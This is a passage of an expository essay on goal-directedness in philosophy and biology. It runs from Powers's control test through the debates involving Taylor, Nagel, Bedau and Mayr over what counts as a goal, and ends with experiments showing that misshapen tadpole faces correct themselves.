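where V_obs is the observed variance of the bar's position and V_exp is the variance it would have if the handle and the disturbance moved it independently. S is about 0 for a bar that nobody is controlling. For the chosen bar it was typically between −4 and −9, which means that the bar moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as expected. Covering that bar with a strip of cardboard ended the control, while covering the others made no difference.

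The test can find only goals that the tester thinks of. When Powers asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, some kept two bars level with each other while both moved up and down. A tester who considered each bar separately would have rejected all four guesses and might have concluded that the subject had no goal. Powers counted 16 aspects of this simple display that a subject could hold constant, though only one at a time.

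The test also reveals little about how the system achieves control. In another experiment, Powers changed the link between the handle and the bar so that the handle had more effect near the edges of the screen than in the centre. Most subjects did not notice, and their errors stayed at about 2 per cent. The relation between the disturbance and their hand movements changed exactly as the new link required, so the curve Powers measured described his apparatus rather than the person holding the handle.

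### Does the definition cover too much?

In the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 essay, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, and Taylor answered them. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) objected to nearly all of the essay's definitions. If behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, he noted, then a completely static object "behaves" whenever something near it moves.

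He also took "correlation" to mean simply that two things stand in some relation to each other. On that reading, a driverless car with a jammed throttle has a goal when it ends up against a tree, because it supplies its own energy and reaches a final condition that involves another object.

Requiring negative feedback excludes the car, since no signal from the tree steered it. But Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly assuming human purposes. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, but it also burns fuel and clicks. Perhaps we call the steady temperature its goal only because we bought the thermostat to maintain it.

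In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their essay. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car that chases a man down a road. They asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a driver. They also denied that a machine's goal is whatever its designer intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their point that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes.

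Powers's test gives cyberneticists a better answer on the thermostat than they had in 1950. If someone opens a window, the thermostat cancels most of the effect on the temperature by burning more fuel. The test therefore identifies temperature, not fuel consumption, as the goal, regardless of what the owner wanted. This answers the objection that the choice of goal is arbitrary, but not the objection that too many things count as having goals. A toilet cistern also passes, because it refills to the same level after every flush.

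Taylor would not have accepted the cistern or the torpedo. When Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that he had offered no account of his own, he proposed one based on desire and belief, either of which could be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair. This account excludes the cistern, but it also excludes a growing embryo and makes purpose much harder to test from outside. Okasha explains that Mayr wanted an extra condition of a different kind because he thought feedback merely makes a goal-directed process more precise.

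### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties that are harder to answer. The 1943 definition requires another object or event for the system to reach, and signals that come from it. But people can purposefully search for things that do not exist. Explorers spent years looking for the golden city of El Dorado, which could not have sent them any signals.

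The best reply is that feedback doesn't require signals from the goal. In Powers's model, the system senses the current state of a variable and compares it with a reference signal, an internal standard for what that variable should be. A thermostat set to 25 degrees in a house with a broken boiler keeps calling for heat because its reading of 12 degrees is below its setting, even though no room in the house is at 25 degrees.

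This works well for thermostats, but it gives up part of the original programme. The 1943 essay was supposed to define purpose without looking inside the object, and this account puts the goal inside it. A number on a dial is also a very simple standard. Explaining how the explorers had a golden city in mind requires a theory of how minds represent things, which feedback does not provide.

Scheffler's other difficulty concerns systems that fail. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. If a goal is an outcome that the system reaches, the cat has no goal. If a system can have a goal it never reaches, something else must determine what that goal is, and the cat's crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as for a mouse. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby notes that it also arises for a machine that always overshoots and never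 recovers, since there are no successes from which to infer its goal.

An obvious response is to ask what the cat would do in other circumstances. If a mouse came out, the cat would chase it and keep chasing it around the furniture. A tester can check this by releasing a mouse, which turns the philosophical problem into an experiment.

As a definition, though, it faces counterexamples. Suppose the mouse that comes out is so large that the cat runs away. The cat was waiting for a mouse but did not chase the one that appeared. Adding the condition "unless something interfered with its pursuit of its goal" would make the definition of a goal circular. Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions of this type either have counterexamples or become empty. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define fragility by what a glass would do if someone dropped it, since a fragile glass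 might have a protector who would always catch it. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of a system, perhaps a kind of power, that explains what the system would do rather than just summarizing it.

A tester can use these conditionals as evidence without treating them as a definition. Releasing a mouse, a bird and a clockwork toy in front of the cat on different days would rule out many guesses about the cat's goal. But if the cat chased all three, the tester still would not know whether it was after prey or after anything small that moves.

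## Convergence without purpose: open systems and the marble in the bowl

Scheffler's cat has a goal that it may never reach, whereas many physical systems repeatedly reach the same end and nobody thinks they have a goal.

Von Bertalanffy drew attention to such systems to answer Driesch. He accepted that embryos are equifinal but denied that this requires an entelechy. In his view, they are equifinal because organisms are open systems, with material constantly entering and leaving them. A candle flame is also an open system, while a sealed flask is closed.

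### Settling at a steady state

His simplest example is a vessel into which a substance flows at a constant rate, a, while a reaction uses it up in proportion to the amount present, x. The amount changes at the rate

dx/dt = a − kx

where k is the reaction constant. Suppose that 10 grams flow in every hour and k is 0.2 per hour. If the vessel holds less than 50 grams, the reaction uses up less than 10 grams an hour, so the amount rises. If it holds more than 50 grams, the amount falls. At a/k = 50 grams, gains and losses balance. The solution of the equation is

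x(t) = a/k + (x₀ − a/k)e^(−kt)

The starting amount, x₀, appears only in the second term, which shrinks towards zero. A vessel that starts empty and one that starts with 200 grams therefore end up in the same state:

| Hours | Grams, starting from 0 | Grams, starting from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.6 | 105.2 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 70.3 |
| 20 | 49.1 | 52.7 |
| 30 | 49.9 | 50.4 |

In a sealed flask where substance A turns into B and back again, the reaction might balance when there is three times as much B as A. A flask that starts with 100 grams of A would then end with 25 grams of A and 75 of B, while one that starts with 200 grams of A would end with 50 and 150. Nothing can enter or leave, so the total never changes, and two flasks with different totals cannot end up with the same contents. Von Bertalanffy stated as a theorem that a closed system cannot be equifinal with regard to all its components.

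The word "all" matters because the flask always ends with the same ratio of B to A, so a tester who chose that ratio as the target set would find perfect equifinality in a closed system. Being open doesn't guarantee equifinality either. Von Bertalanffy's result assumes that the system reaches a steady state and that its equations have a suitable form, as simple linear ones do. A gas burner with a steady supply of gas and air can stay lit or unlit indefinitely, depending on whether somebody held a match to it.

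He also applied the idea to growth. He assumed that an animal builds tissue in proportion to the surface through which it absorbs food, and breaks tissue down in proportion to its weight, W. Surface increases as the two-thirds power of weight, so

dW/dt = ηW^(2/3) − κW

where η and κ are constants for the species. Growth stops when W = (η/κ)³, whatever the animal weighed at the start. In one experiment he cites, a vitamin deficiency stopped young rats growing on their 50th day. Once they had a normal diet again, they reached the normal adult weight, only later.

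None of this explains how half an embryo makes a gut, and von Bertalanffy said that his general equations could not explain particular phenomena. But they show that equifinality does not require a non-physical cause. He also thought that embryos lose their ability to recover because their parts depend less and less on one another as they develop. Once each part follows its own course, removing one changes the result.

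This answer to Driesch weakens the test, since nobody thinks the vessel is trying to contain 50 grams. If a steady inflow and a reaction are enough to produce equifinality, equifinality alone is weak evidence of purpose.

The vessel still differs from a thermostat. A house whose stove burns at a constant rate behaves like the vessel and reaches the same temperature whether it starts hot or cold. If someone opens a window, the house settles at a lower temperature, whereas a thermostat would cancel most of the drop. Changing only the starting temperature would not reveal this difference.

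### The marble problem

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back. It has both plasticity and persistence. This is a difficulty for the systems view, which holds that goal-directedness is a pattern of compensating behaviour that follows from how a system's parts are organised. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended this view, admitted that the two properties belong to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

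One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel refused, because a term that applied to almost everything would be useless. Bedau adds that accepting it would mean assigning the wrong goals to broken systems. If a faulty thermostat never switches the boiler off, the house may settle at 35 degrees from any starting temperature, but it would be odd to call 35 degrees the thermostat's goal.

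Another response is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau points out that there are probably undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody. And caring a great deal about whether the marble reaches the bottom doesn't give the marble a goal.

James's obstacle test does not help much, because it can exclude a thermostat along with the marble. A marble that rolls into a dent halfway down the bowl stays there, whereas James's Romeo would find a way around the obstacle. But if someone puts a candle under the thermostat's sensor, the boiler stays off while the rest of the house gets cold.

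### Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a more technical condition, which he called directive correlation. An earlier circumstance affects both the system's surroundings and its response, so that each state of the surroundings is paired with a particular response. Every such pair leads to the same outcome, and no other combination does. With a thermostat, the earlier circumstance might be a cold night, which makes the house lose more heat and the boiler produce more. The house stays at 20 degrees if it loses two kilowatts and the boiler produces two, or if it loses five and the boiler produces five, but not if it loses five and the boiler produces two.

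Sommerhoff also required that the matched variables be able to vary independently. No law of nature prevents a boiler from producing two kilowatts while a house is losing five. But when a marble is three centimetres up the side of a given bowl, only one force pulling it back is possible. His condition therefore rules out the marble but not the heating system, as expected.

But directive correlation also occurs in systems without goals. Suppose two similar logs float side by side on a pond with a plank across them. When rain raises the water, both logs rise equally and the plank stays level. The plank is level only if the logs are at equal heights, and they could be at any heights if they weren't floating. This meets the definition of directive correlation, but neither the logs nor the plank has a goal.

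In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasized the range of circumstances in which a system reaches a given end, which he called its variancy. The larger this range, the more plastic the behaviour. This criterion does not exclude the marble, which reaches the bottom from every point inside the rim. A thermostat has a narrower range in one respect, because it fails whenever the weather is too cold for the boiler.

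Braithwaite thought that explaining behaviour by its goal was most useful when people had learned from experience the range of conditions in which it reaches that goal, and could not work out the range from known causal laws. That gives a physicist little reason to talk about the marble's goal. It also makes the marble's status depend on how much physics the observer knows. The idea of plasticity does not specify what produces it. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, even builds on Braithwaite's 1947 version to define a kind of goal-directedness that most materialists would say does not exist.

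Ranking systems by their persistence also produces strange results. Okasha observes that people often pursue a goal briefly and then change it or give up, so a marble, which never does either, would rank above them.

Nagel's 1977 condition, known as orthogonality, comes from Sommerhoff. It requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, so that within limits the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any values of the others. His main example was the water in a mammal's blood. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, which together keep the blood at about 90 per cent water.

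Nagel did not make it clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several readings, and then a separate proposal about causal complexity, and finds a problem with each:

| What the condition requires | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the temperature that changes the band's length are independent |
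| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies |
| The independent restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles do not qualify, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most goal-directed systems do not qualify, because they keep these forces in balance |
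| The forces are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | The marble qualifies, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
| The link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum qualifies |

The fifth row contains Nagel's considered view. He defended it with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up and reduce its supply of steam. When the governor is detached from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. The connection between speed and spread comes from how the machine was assembled, not from a law of nature alone.

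Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. How hard a marble three centimetres from the centre gets pulled back depends on the shape of the bowl as well as on gravity. He is right. Laws and structure both contribute in each case, so Nagel's distinction cannot separate the cases.

Bedau's objection in the last row is less convincing. His elaborate pendulum has a magnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These additions make the pendulum complicated, but no part of it registers how far the bob has swung and adjusts the pull accordingly.

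A thermostat and a Watt governor each have a separate part that senses the controlled variable and can be made to misread it. A tester can warm the thermostat's sensor by hand and watch the house get cold, or hold the governor's arms apart and watch the engine slow down. The marble has no separate part that could misread its position. Requiring such a part for goal-directedness would exclude the marble and every pendulum in the table. This requirement is close to the last step of Powers's test, which checks whether the system can sense the variable it controls.

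Bedau thinks conditions based on internal mechanisms such as feedback loops fail for similar reasons, and some natural systems support him. On a rocky planet with oceans and volcanoes, warmth speeds up the chemical breakdown of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. When the planet cools, the breakdown slows, and volcanic carbon dioxide builds up and warms it again. The correction works through the carbon dioxide level, much as the thermostat's works through its sensor, and the loop could run on a planet with no life. It is hard to say whether such a loop has a goal, but most people would probably say it doesn't.

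### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its governor, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anyone.

Bedau then imagines the marble and bowl as an organ that helps an animal keep its balance, and as an instrument people use to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but now it is part of a goal-directed system. He concludes that a system's causal workings cannot settle whether its behaviour is goal-directed.

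On his account, "good for a plant" means promoting interests that the plant has regardless of what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so water isn't good for it.

Bedau offers value as a necessary condition, not a complete definition. He also allows that the behaviour need not actually benefit anyone, since a person may only have believed or intended that it would, as with useless inventions.

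His example can be read another way, though, because it adds a feedback loop as well as a benefit. The marble can help an animal keep its balance only if something registers the marble's position and muscles respond. Bedau answers that complexity is not enough, because a marble and bowl could be part of a complicated solar system without acquiring a goal. But no part of that solar system responds to the marble's position.

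A fairer comparison would be a platform that formed by accident, is of no use to anyone, and uses the marble to keep itself level. A defender of the systems view would say that the platform is directed towards being level, and Bedau would have to deny it. Intuitions about marbles do not settle this disagreement, and neither does a perturbation experiment, since the platform would correct its tilt whichever view is right.

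*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a more physical version of the idea that goals involve the good of the system. Some courses of events preserve an organism's organisation and others lead to its breakdown. It treats goal-directedness as the tendency to maintain, recover or generate the conditions that support the organism's survival. This is easier to test than whether something has interests, but it fits some goals badly. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* notes that a system's goals can be independent of its survival or even work against it.

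### Attractors far from equilibrium

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) returns to the mathematics of steady states and treats a goal as an attractor of a dynamical system. The usual signs of goal-directedness follow from this. Every starting state in the attractor's basin leads to the attractor (equifinality), but the paths differ (plasticity). A disturbance that does not push the system out of the basin does not change where it ends up (persistence).

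Heylighen excludes the marble by also requiring the attractor to be far from equilibrium, so that the system needs a continuous supply of energy or matter to stay there. A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs neither. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), he added this restriction because a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

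The restriction has a physical basis, so it doesn't have to rest on intuition, which would make it look like a patch. Correcting an error usually takes work, and, as von Bertalanffy stressed, a system in equilibrium can't do any. When somebody pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, the push supplies the energy that brings it back, whereas a thermostat corrects the temperature with energy from the boiler's fuel. This difference in the source of energy can be measured.

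Being far from equilibrium doesn't separate systems with goals from systems without them. A table tennis ball can hover in the stream of air from a hairdryer, and if someone nudges it sideways, it moves back to the middle, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The hairdryer uses power all the time, and the ball drops as soon as the air stops. A whirlpool in a bath is also far from equilibrium, and it has no goal either.

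Heylighen argues that suitable attractors tend to arise in complex networks of reactions, which then maintain themselves. Requiring goal-directed systems to maintain themselves would exclude the ball and the hairdryer, since the ball does nothing to keep the hairdryer running. But it would also exclude thermostats and homing torpedoes, which do not maintain themselves.

Cool and colleagues object that the energy condition excludes too much. They studied patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid has a value between 0 and 1 that changes according to the values around it. Some patterns keep their shape as they travel across the grid. The researchers hid parts of the grid, so that nearby cells received no information from them. They then tested four of these travelling patterns in ten layouts, starting each pattern in 360 directions per layout. Three of the four tended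 to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died when it reached one.

Cool and colleagues also placed a blind patch, three cells by three, at each active point of each pattern. The patterns that recovered returned to their usual form but often headed in a new direction. Large turns came only after slow recoveries in which the pattern had become badly distorted. They call this partial equifinality, because the pattern recovers its form but not its heading, and the change of heading takes it away from danger. A tester who had included the heading in the target set would have counted these recoveries as failures.

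Lenia has no quantity that corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's condition does not obviously apply to it. Cool and colleagues suggest placing marbles, Lenia patterns and organisms on a single scale by the structure of their attractors and basins, but leave open whether this would work. On such a scale, the marble would rank near the bottom rather than be excluded.

### McShea's fields

Lee's co-author Daniel McShea also accepts the marble as goal-directed. According to his field theory, a goal-directed system is a small thing inside a larger field that directs it. For example, the sound spreading from a ship directs a torpedo, and a chemical gradient directs a bacterium. The field covers a wide area and changes slowly compared with the thing inside it, so it can guide the torpedo or the bacterium from many starting points and after many disturbances. McShea thinks this is how equifinality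 comes about in practice.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, illustrate this kind of arrangement with a helium balloon drifting around a room. Each helium atom moves freely inside, but on average the atoms move with the balloon.

On this theory, the marble and bowl have the same structure, so the marble is goal-directed to a very slight degree. Lee and McShea have tried to measure degrees of goal-directedness. Treating it as a matter of degree removes the need for a condition that excludes marbles but keeps thermostats. Giving up the search for that condition loses less than it seems to, because the search relied on the assumption that people can tell which systems have goals. Okasha doubts this and suggests that torpedoes, embryos and migrating birds may have little in common except that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim.

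Field theory is right that a torpedo's information about where the ship is comes from the sound and not from its electronics. But the sound does not determine how the torpedo responds, since reversing two wires would make the same torpedo turn away. McShea's own example of a neon restaurant sign raises the same difficulty. The sign guides hungry drivers to the restaurant, a moth flies to the sign itself, and a coyote keeps away from both. The light is the same for all three, so the difference between their goals must come from inside them. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose account Nagel rejected, thought it came from a program.

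## Mayr's teleonomy: an endpoint stored in a program

Mayr called this kind of goal-directedness *teleonomy*. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the term in 1958, when he proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead of "teleological". To many biologists, teleology suggested that a future end causes the events leading up to it. Pittendrigh wanted biologists to be able to say that a turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs without implying that the future egg-laying causes her to come ashore.

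Hennig (2011) points out in *Teleonomy* that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used "teleonomic" in 1937 much as Pittendrigh later did. Allport wanted to describe what a person is habitually trying to do without assuming an inner trait that makes the person do it. Both he and Pittendrigh separated describing end-directed behaviour from explaining it. Pittendrigh also thought that an observer can recognise some ends just by watching, which would suit anyone who tests for goals by observing behaviour.

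Mayr gave the word a narrower meaning. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993) reproduces part of a 1961 essay in which Mayr explains purposeful action by programming. A bird that starts its migration acts purposefully because it is programmed to, and its action is no more and no less purposive than a suitably programmed computer's. Mayr at first applied "teleonomic" to systems that run on a program. *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (Mayr, 1974) applied it to processes and behaviour instead, because something static is not moving toward a goal. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) kept this usage, in which a teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program".

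### An endpoint and a program

Mayr defines a process as teleonomic if it has an endpoint and a program guides it there. The endpoint can be a bodily structure, a physiological state, a place or an act. Okasha's example is a salmon's journey home, which stops when the fish reaches the stream where it hatched.

Mayr defined a program as information, coded or arranged in advance, that steers a process towards a goal. It contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. It is also a material thing that exists before the process begins, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. This also solves Scheffler's problem of missing goals. If a salmon's home stream has dried up, the fish can still have that stream as its goal, because the goal is stored in the program.

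Mayr contrasted teleonomic processes with *teleomatic* ones, which reach an end simply by following natural laws. A rock dropped into a well stops at the bottom, and a red-hot piece of iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings. The marble in the bowl is also teleomatic, so Mayr can exclude it without Nagel's difficult requirement of independent variables.

The German philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone falls predictably when dropped, so it too could count as programmed. Mayr replied that a falling stone that happened to kill somebody in the mountains would then have been programmed to kill. This reply is unfair to Engels, since nobody could have predicted the death from the stone alone. Mayr's better point was that programs are specific and often unique, whereas every lump of uranium decays according to the same law.

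Hennig also argues that Mayr's definitions make bone growth both teleomatic and teleonomic. Mayr described teleomatic processes as regulated by external forces, and the genes that regulate bone growth are outside the growth process, even though they are inside the animal. Mayr could avoid this by dropping the word "external" and relying on programs alone, but the distinction would then depend on what counts as a program.

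Mayr distinguished several kinds of program. A closed program has complete instructions in the animal's DNA, and he thought most insect instincts were like this. An open program leaves room for information that the animal picks up during its life. A gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns which individual to follow from early experience. Other programs are outside the genes. When a turkey cock displays to a hen, the program that controls his movements is in his nervous system, although his genes guided its construction.

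Open programs matter to a tester because two goslings with identical genes can have different goals. The tester could find out which goose each gosling follows by moving the geese apart, but not by reading the goslings' DNA.

Mayr was less consistent about machines. In 1974 he suggested that "teleonomic" might also cover artifacts arranged to produce a wanted result, such as loaded dice. In his 1992 paper he regarded artifacts as mere analogues, yet he also treated biological programs as strictly equivalent to those of information theory, and a program's origin as irrelevant to its definition. By that definition, a programmed computer seems to qualify. The loaded die is a much worse candidate. It lands on six from a wide range of throws only because of where its weight is, so it is more like the marble than like a migrating bird.

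### Why Mayr demoted feedback

Mayr thought the cyberneticists had mistaken negative feedback, a real feature of goal-directed processes, for the essence of purpose. In his view, feedback makes a process reach its goal more precisely, whereas the program starts the process and determines the goal. In a passage that Junger reproduces, Mayr argues that the person who sets a thermostat, not the thermostat, determines the temperature of the house, and that the naval officer who fires a torpedo determines which ship it will chase.

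These examples are awkward for him, because the householder and the officer are outside their machines, while a program is supposed to be inside the organism. The setting on the thermostat's dial would be a better parallel. Like the reference signal in Powers's model, it specifies what the feedback loop should maintain. On this reading, Mayr and Powers agree that a loop needs a standard to correct towards, and that the standard may rarely be met without the loop. They differ over which of the two makes the behaviour goal-directed.

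For Nagel, plasticity and persistence are part of what it is to be goal-directed, but for Mayr they are only evidence of it, so equifinality can mislead in both directions. A marble converges without a program. An insect that carries out an inherited sequence of movements without checking the results does have a program, so its behaviour is goal-directed on Mayr's definition, but a perturbation test would miss this if a slight nudge made the behaviour fail every time.

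Mayr still needed this kind of evidence because, as he acknowledged, biologists knew little about the molecular basis of these programs, so he inferred their existence from behaviour. He also expected most programmed processes to withstand disturbances. He noted that development is always in danger of going off course and that many feedback devices bring it back. Equifinality is therefore a good reason to suspect a program, unless natural laws alone would have produced the same convergence.

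### Nagel's objections

Nagel criticised the program view in *Goal-directed processes in biology* (1977). He found the idea of an open program obscure and raised three further objections, which Okasha sets out.

One concerns the knee reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the leg kicks. This response seems to be programmed, since the nervous system is built to produce it, but it does not seem to be directed at anything. Mayr answered that some reflexes are plainly teleonomic, such as the blink that protects the eye from an approaching object. He suggested that the knee jerk may be an irrelevant by-product of certain nerves, as heart sounds are irrelevant to the heart's work.

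But this answer makes usefulness an additional condition, whereas Mayr said elsewhere that it was enough to know that a program causes the process to be goal-directed. A better reply comes from physiology. The knee jerk is a stretch reflex, and such reflexes help keep a standing person upright. If the knee begins to bend, the thigh muscle stretches, and the reflex makes it contract. The doctor's hammer stretches the muscle while the leg is hanging loose, so the resulting kick is pointless, much like a thermostat's response when someone warms its sensor by hand.

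Nagel's second objection was that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic processes. Mayr wanted to include clocks, but a wound clock runs by the laws of mechanics as automatically as hot iron cools. Mayr's later decision to treat artifacts as analogues removes the clock from dispute but doesn't resolve the difficulty. He insisted that every step in the execution of a program obeys physical laws, so a tadpole also turns into a frog automatically in this sense. The information that guides the change must be what distinguishes the tadpole, and the word "automatic" doesn't help to identify that information.

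Nagel's main argument was that people cannot see programs. We judge that a salmon is heading for its home stream by watching the salmon, and Nagel thought such judgements were reliable. He therefore wanted to define goal-directedness purely by behaviour.

Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, people could recognise gold by its colour and weight, though they sometimes mistook pyrite for it. But a metal is gold because of its atomic number. Similarly, a program could make a process goal-directed even if nobody has ever identified a process as goal-directed by inspecting its program. This reply succeeds against Nagel's argument, but it does not show that such a program exists.

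Hennig has a different reason for keeping programs out of the definition. If "teleonomic" means "goal-directed because of a program", nobody can discover that a teleonomic process has some other cause, because a process with another cause would not count as teleonomic. Pittendrigh's usage let biologists first agree that a process was directed towards an end and then argue about why. Hennig also doubts that different causes produce different kinds of goal-directedness. A real heart and an artificial one have the same function, even though they have it for different reasons.

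### Okasha's alternative

Okasha thinks Mayr was right to look inside the system but probably wrong about what is there. He favours looking inside because behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal, as with Scheffler's cat. He allows that asking what a system would do in other circumstances may help. But in other areas, philosophers who tried to define inner states by outward behaviour have usually done better to refer to the inner states directly instead.

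Behaviour can also suggest the wrong kind of mechanism. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when they lose sight of their prey, and they appear to survey the ground before they set off. They would pass James's test with Romeo. But Okasha reports experiments in which the spiders followed a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, without planning ahead.

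In another of Okasha's examples, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs this to happen to complete its life cycle. Okasha uses the case to show that we can treat an organism as a single agent only if its traits mostly serve the same end. A test of the ant alone could also miss whose goal the behavior serves, because the ant could return to the grass tip from every starting point even though the explanation lay in the parasite.

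Okasha considers Mayr's genetic program a metaphor at best. Genes contribute to all the processes Mayr had in mind, but their activity often depends on signals from outside the genome. That does not fit well with the idea of a set of instructions that starts and directs the process. For example, when Herbst added lithium to the water, sea urchin embryos with ordinary genes developed into different larvae.

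Okasha's preferred candidate is an inner representation of the endpoint. In the simplest version, a system has a state that stands for the goal, compares it with the current situation and acts to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious, and cognitive science already uses unconscious ones. This account accommodates conscious human aims more neatly than Mayr's does, because it treats them as one type of representation among others.

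It is much less clear that embryos fit in. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had suggested that a process can be goal-directed if it comes from an inner state enough like wanting something. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genes resembles a desire to be a frog. Representing a frog is less demanding than wanting to be one, but it is still controversial whether genes represent anything. Tugby, in *Teleology*, quotes an example from Edward Feser. The DNA of bears makes them large and furry, which makes them good mascots for football teams. A theory of genetic representation has to explain why the DNA seems to be "directed at" only the first of these results.

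If no shared inner feature turns up, Okasha thinks we should accept projectivism, the view that observers project goals onto nature. In its favor, he notes that biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" outside neuroscience and psychology. The processes on philosophers' lists also work in very different ways, so knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. And psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Projectivists can still talk about goals, which may help them generate hypotheses. Equifinality would also still be real if projectivism were true, because the half-embryo becomes a whole larva however we describe it.

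### A reply for the systems view

A defender of the systems view can accept much of this and still resist the conclusion. A category can be real even if its members work by different mechanisms. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock share few parts, but both keep time, and engineers can measure how well. Goal-directedness could likewise be a real pattern of organisation that many mechanisms produce.

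Underdetermination is also less of a problem for someone testing for goal-directedness than for someone defining it. Powers could not tell by watching the handle which bar a subject was controlling, but he could after disturbing each of the four bars separately. Appealing to inner representations does not avoid the problem, because behaviour is part of the evidence for what a representation means. To find out that some state in an animal's brain represents its nest, a researcher has to see how the animal uses that state, for instance by altering it and observing where the animal goes.

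The strongest evidence on this side comes from systems that converge without any obvious stored endpoint. No part of the Watt governor obviously represents the engine's proper speed, which depends on the weight of the arms and how they connect to the valve. In the halved frog embryo, the tadpole's proportions emerge from the interaction between Chordin, Sizzled and the enzymes, and neither protein represents a small tadpole. If goal-directedness requires a separate representation of the end, some of the best examples of equifinality may not qualify. A definition of representation loose enough to include the weight of a governor's arms would make the requirement exclude very little.

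The systems view still has to exclude the marble. Requiring a separate part that senses the controlled variable would do so, but that is already a condition on what is inside the system. The remaining disagreement with Okasha is then whether the system must also contain something that specifies the endpoint. Experiments can help settle this for embryos. If a body stores its target separately from the machinery that does the building, an experimenter should be able to change the target, leave the machinery alone, and see the body build something else.

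## Morphogenesis: disturbing and rewriting the target anatomy

Biologists have come close to rewriting the target anatomy in flatworms, which can go on regrowing two heads for months after a brief drug treatment. Most experiments on morphogenesis, the process by which a body takes shape, are simpler. As in Driesch's work on divided embryos, the experimenter disturbs the body and sees whether it still reaches its usual form.

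### Tadpoles with misplaced organs

As a tadpole grows, its eyes, nostrils and jaws shift position. If this process were open-loop, with each organ moving a fixed distance in a fixed direction, an organ that started in the wrong place would also finish in the wrong place.

Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin tested this in 2012 on the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. They interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes, which left many tadpoles with misshapen or misplaced facial organs. They then measured the shapes and positions of these organs over time. Over the first few months, the jaws and the branchial arches, which support the gills, returned towards normal. Misplaced organs at the front of the head moved significantly differently from how they normally do, so they were not just making the usual movements from a different starting position.

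Whether a tadpole's face recovers depends on what went wrong with it. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues deformed tadpoles in four ways. They scored the head cartilage at stage 45, when tadpoles start to feed, and again at stage 49, well before they turn into frogs.

| Treatment | Defects counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
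|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors | Severe | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe | 24% | 12% |
| A molecule that blocks a gene needed for cartilage | All noticeable | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551, a drug that acts on adrenaline receptors | Severe | 90–98% | 90–98% |

No more than 10 per cent of untreated tadpoles had moderate or severe defects at any stage. Thioridazine also shifted the nostrils by more than 10 degrees relative to the midline, but by stage 49 this error was less than 3 degrees. However, some tadpoles with two misshapen eyes corrected only one.

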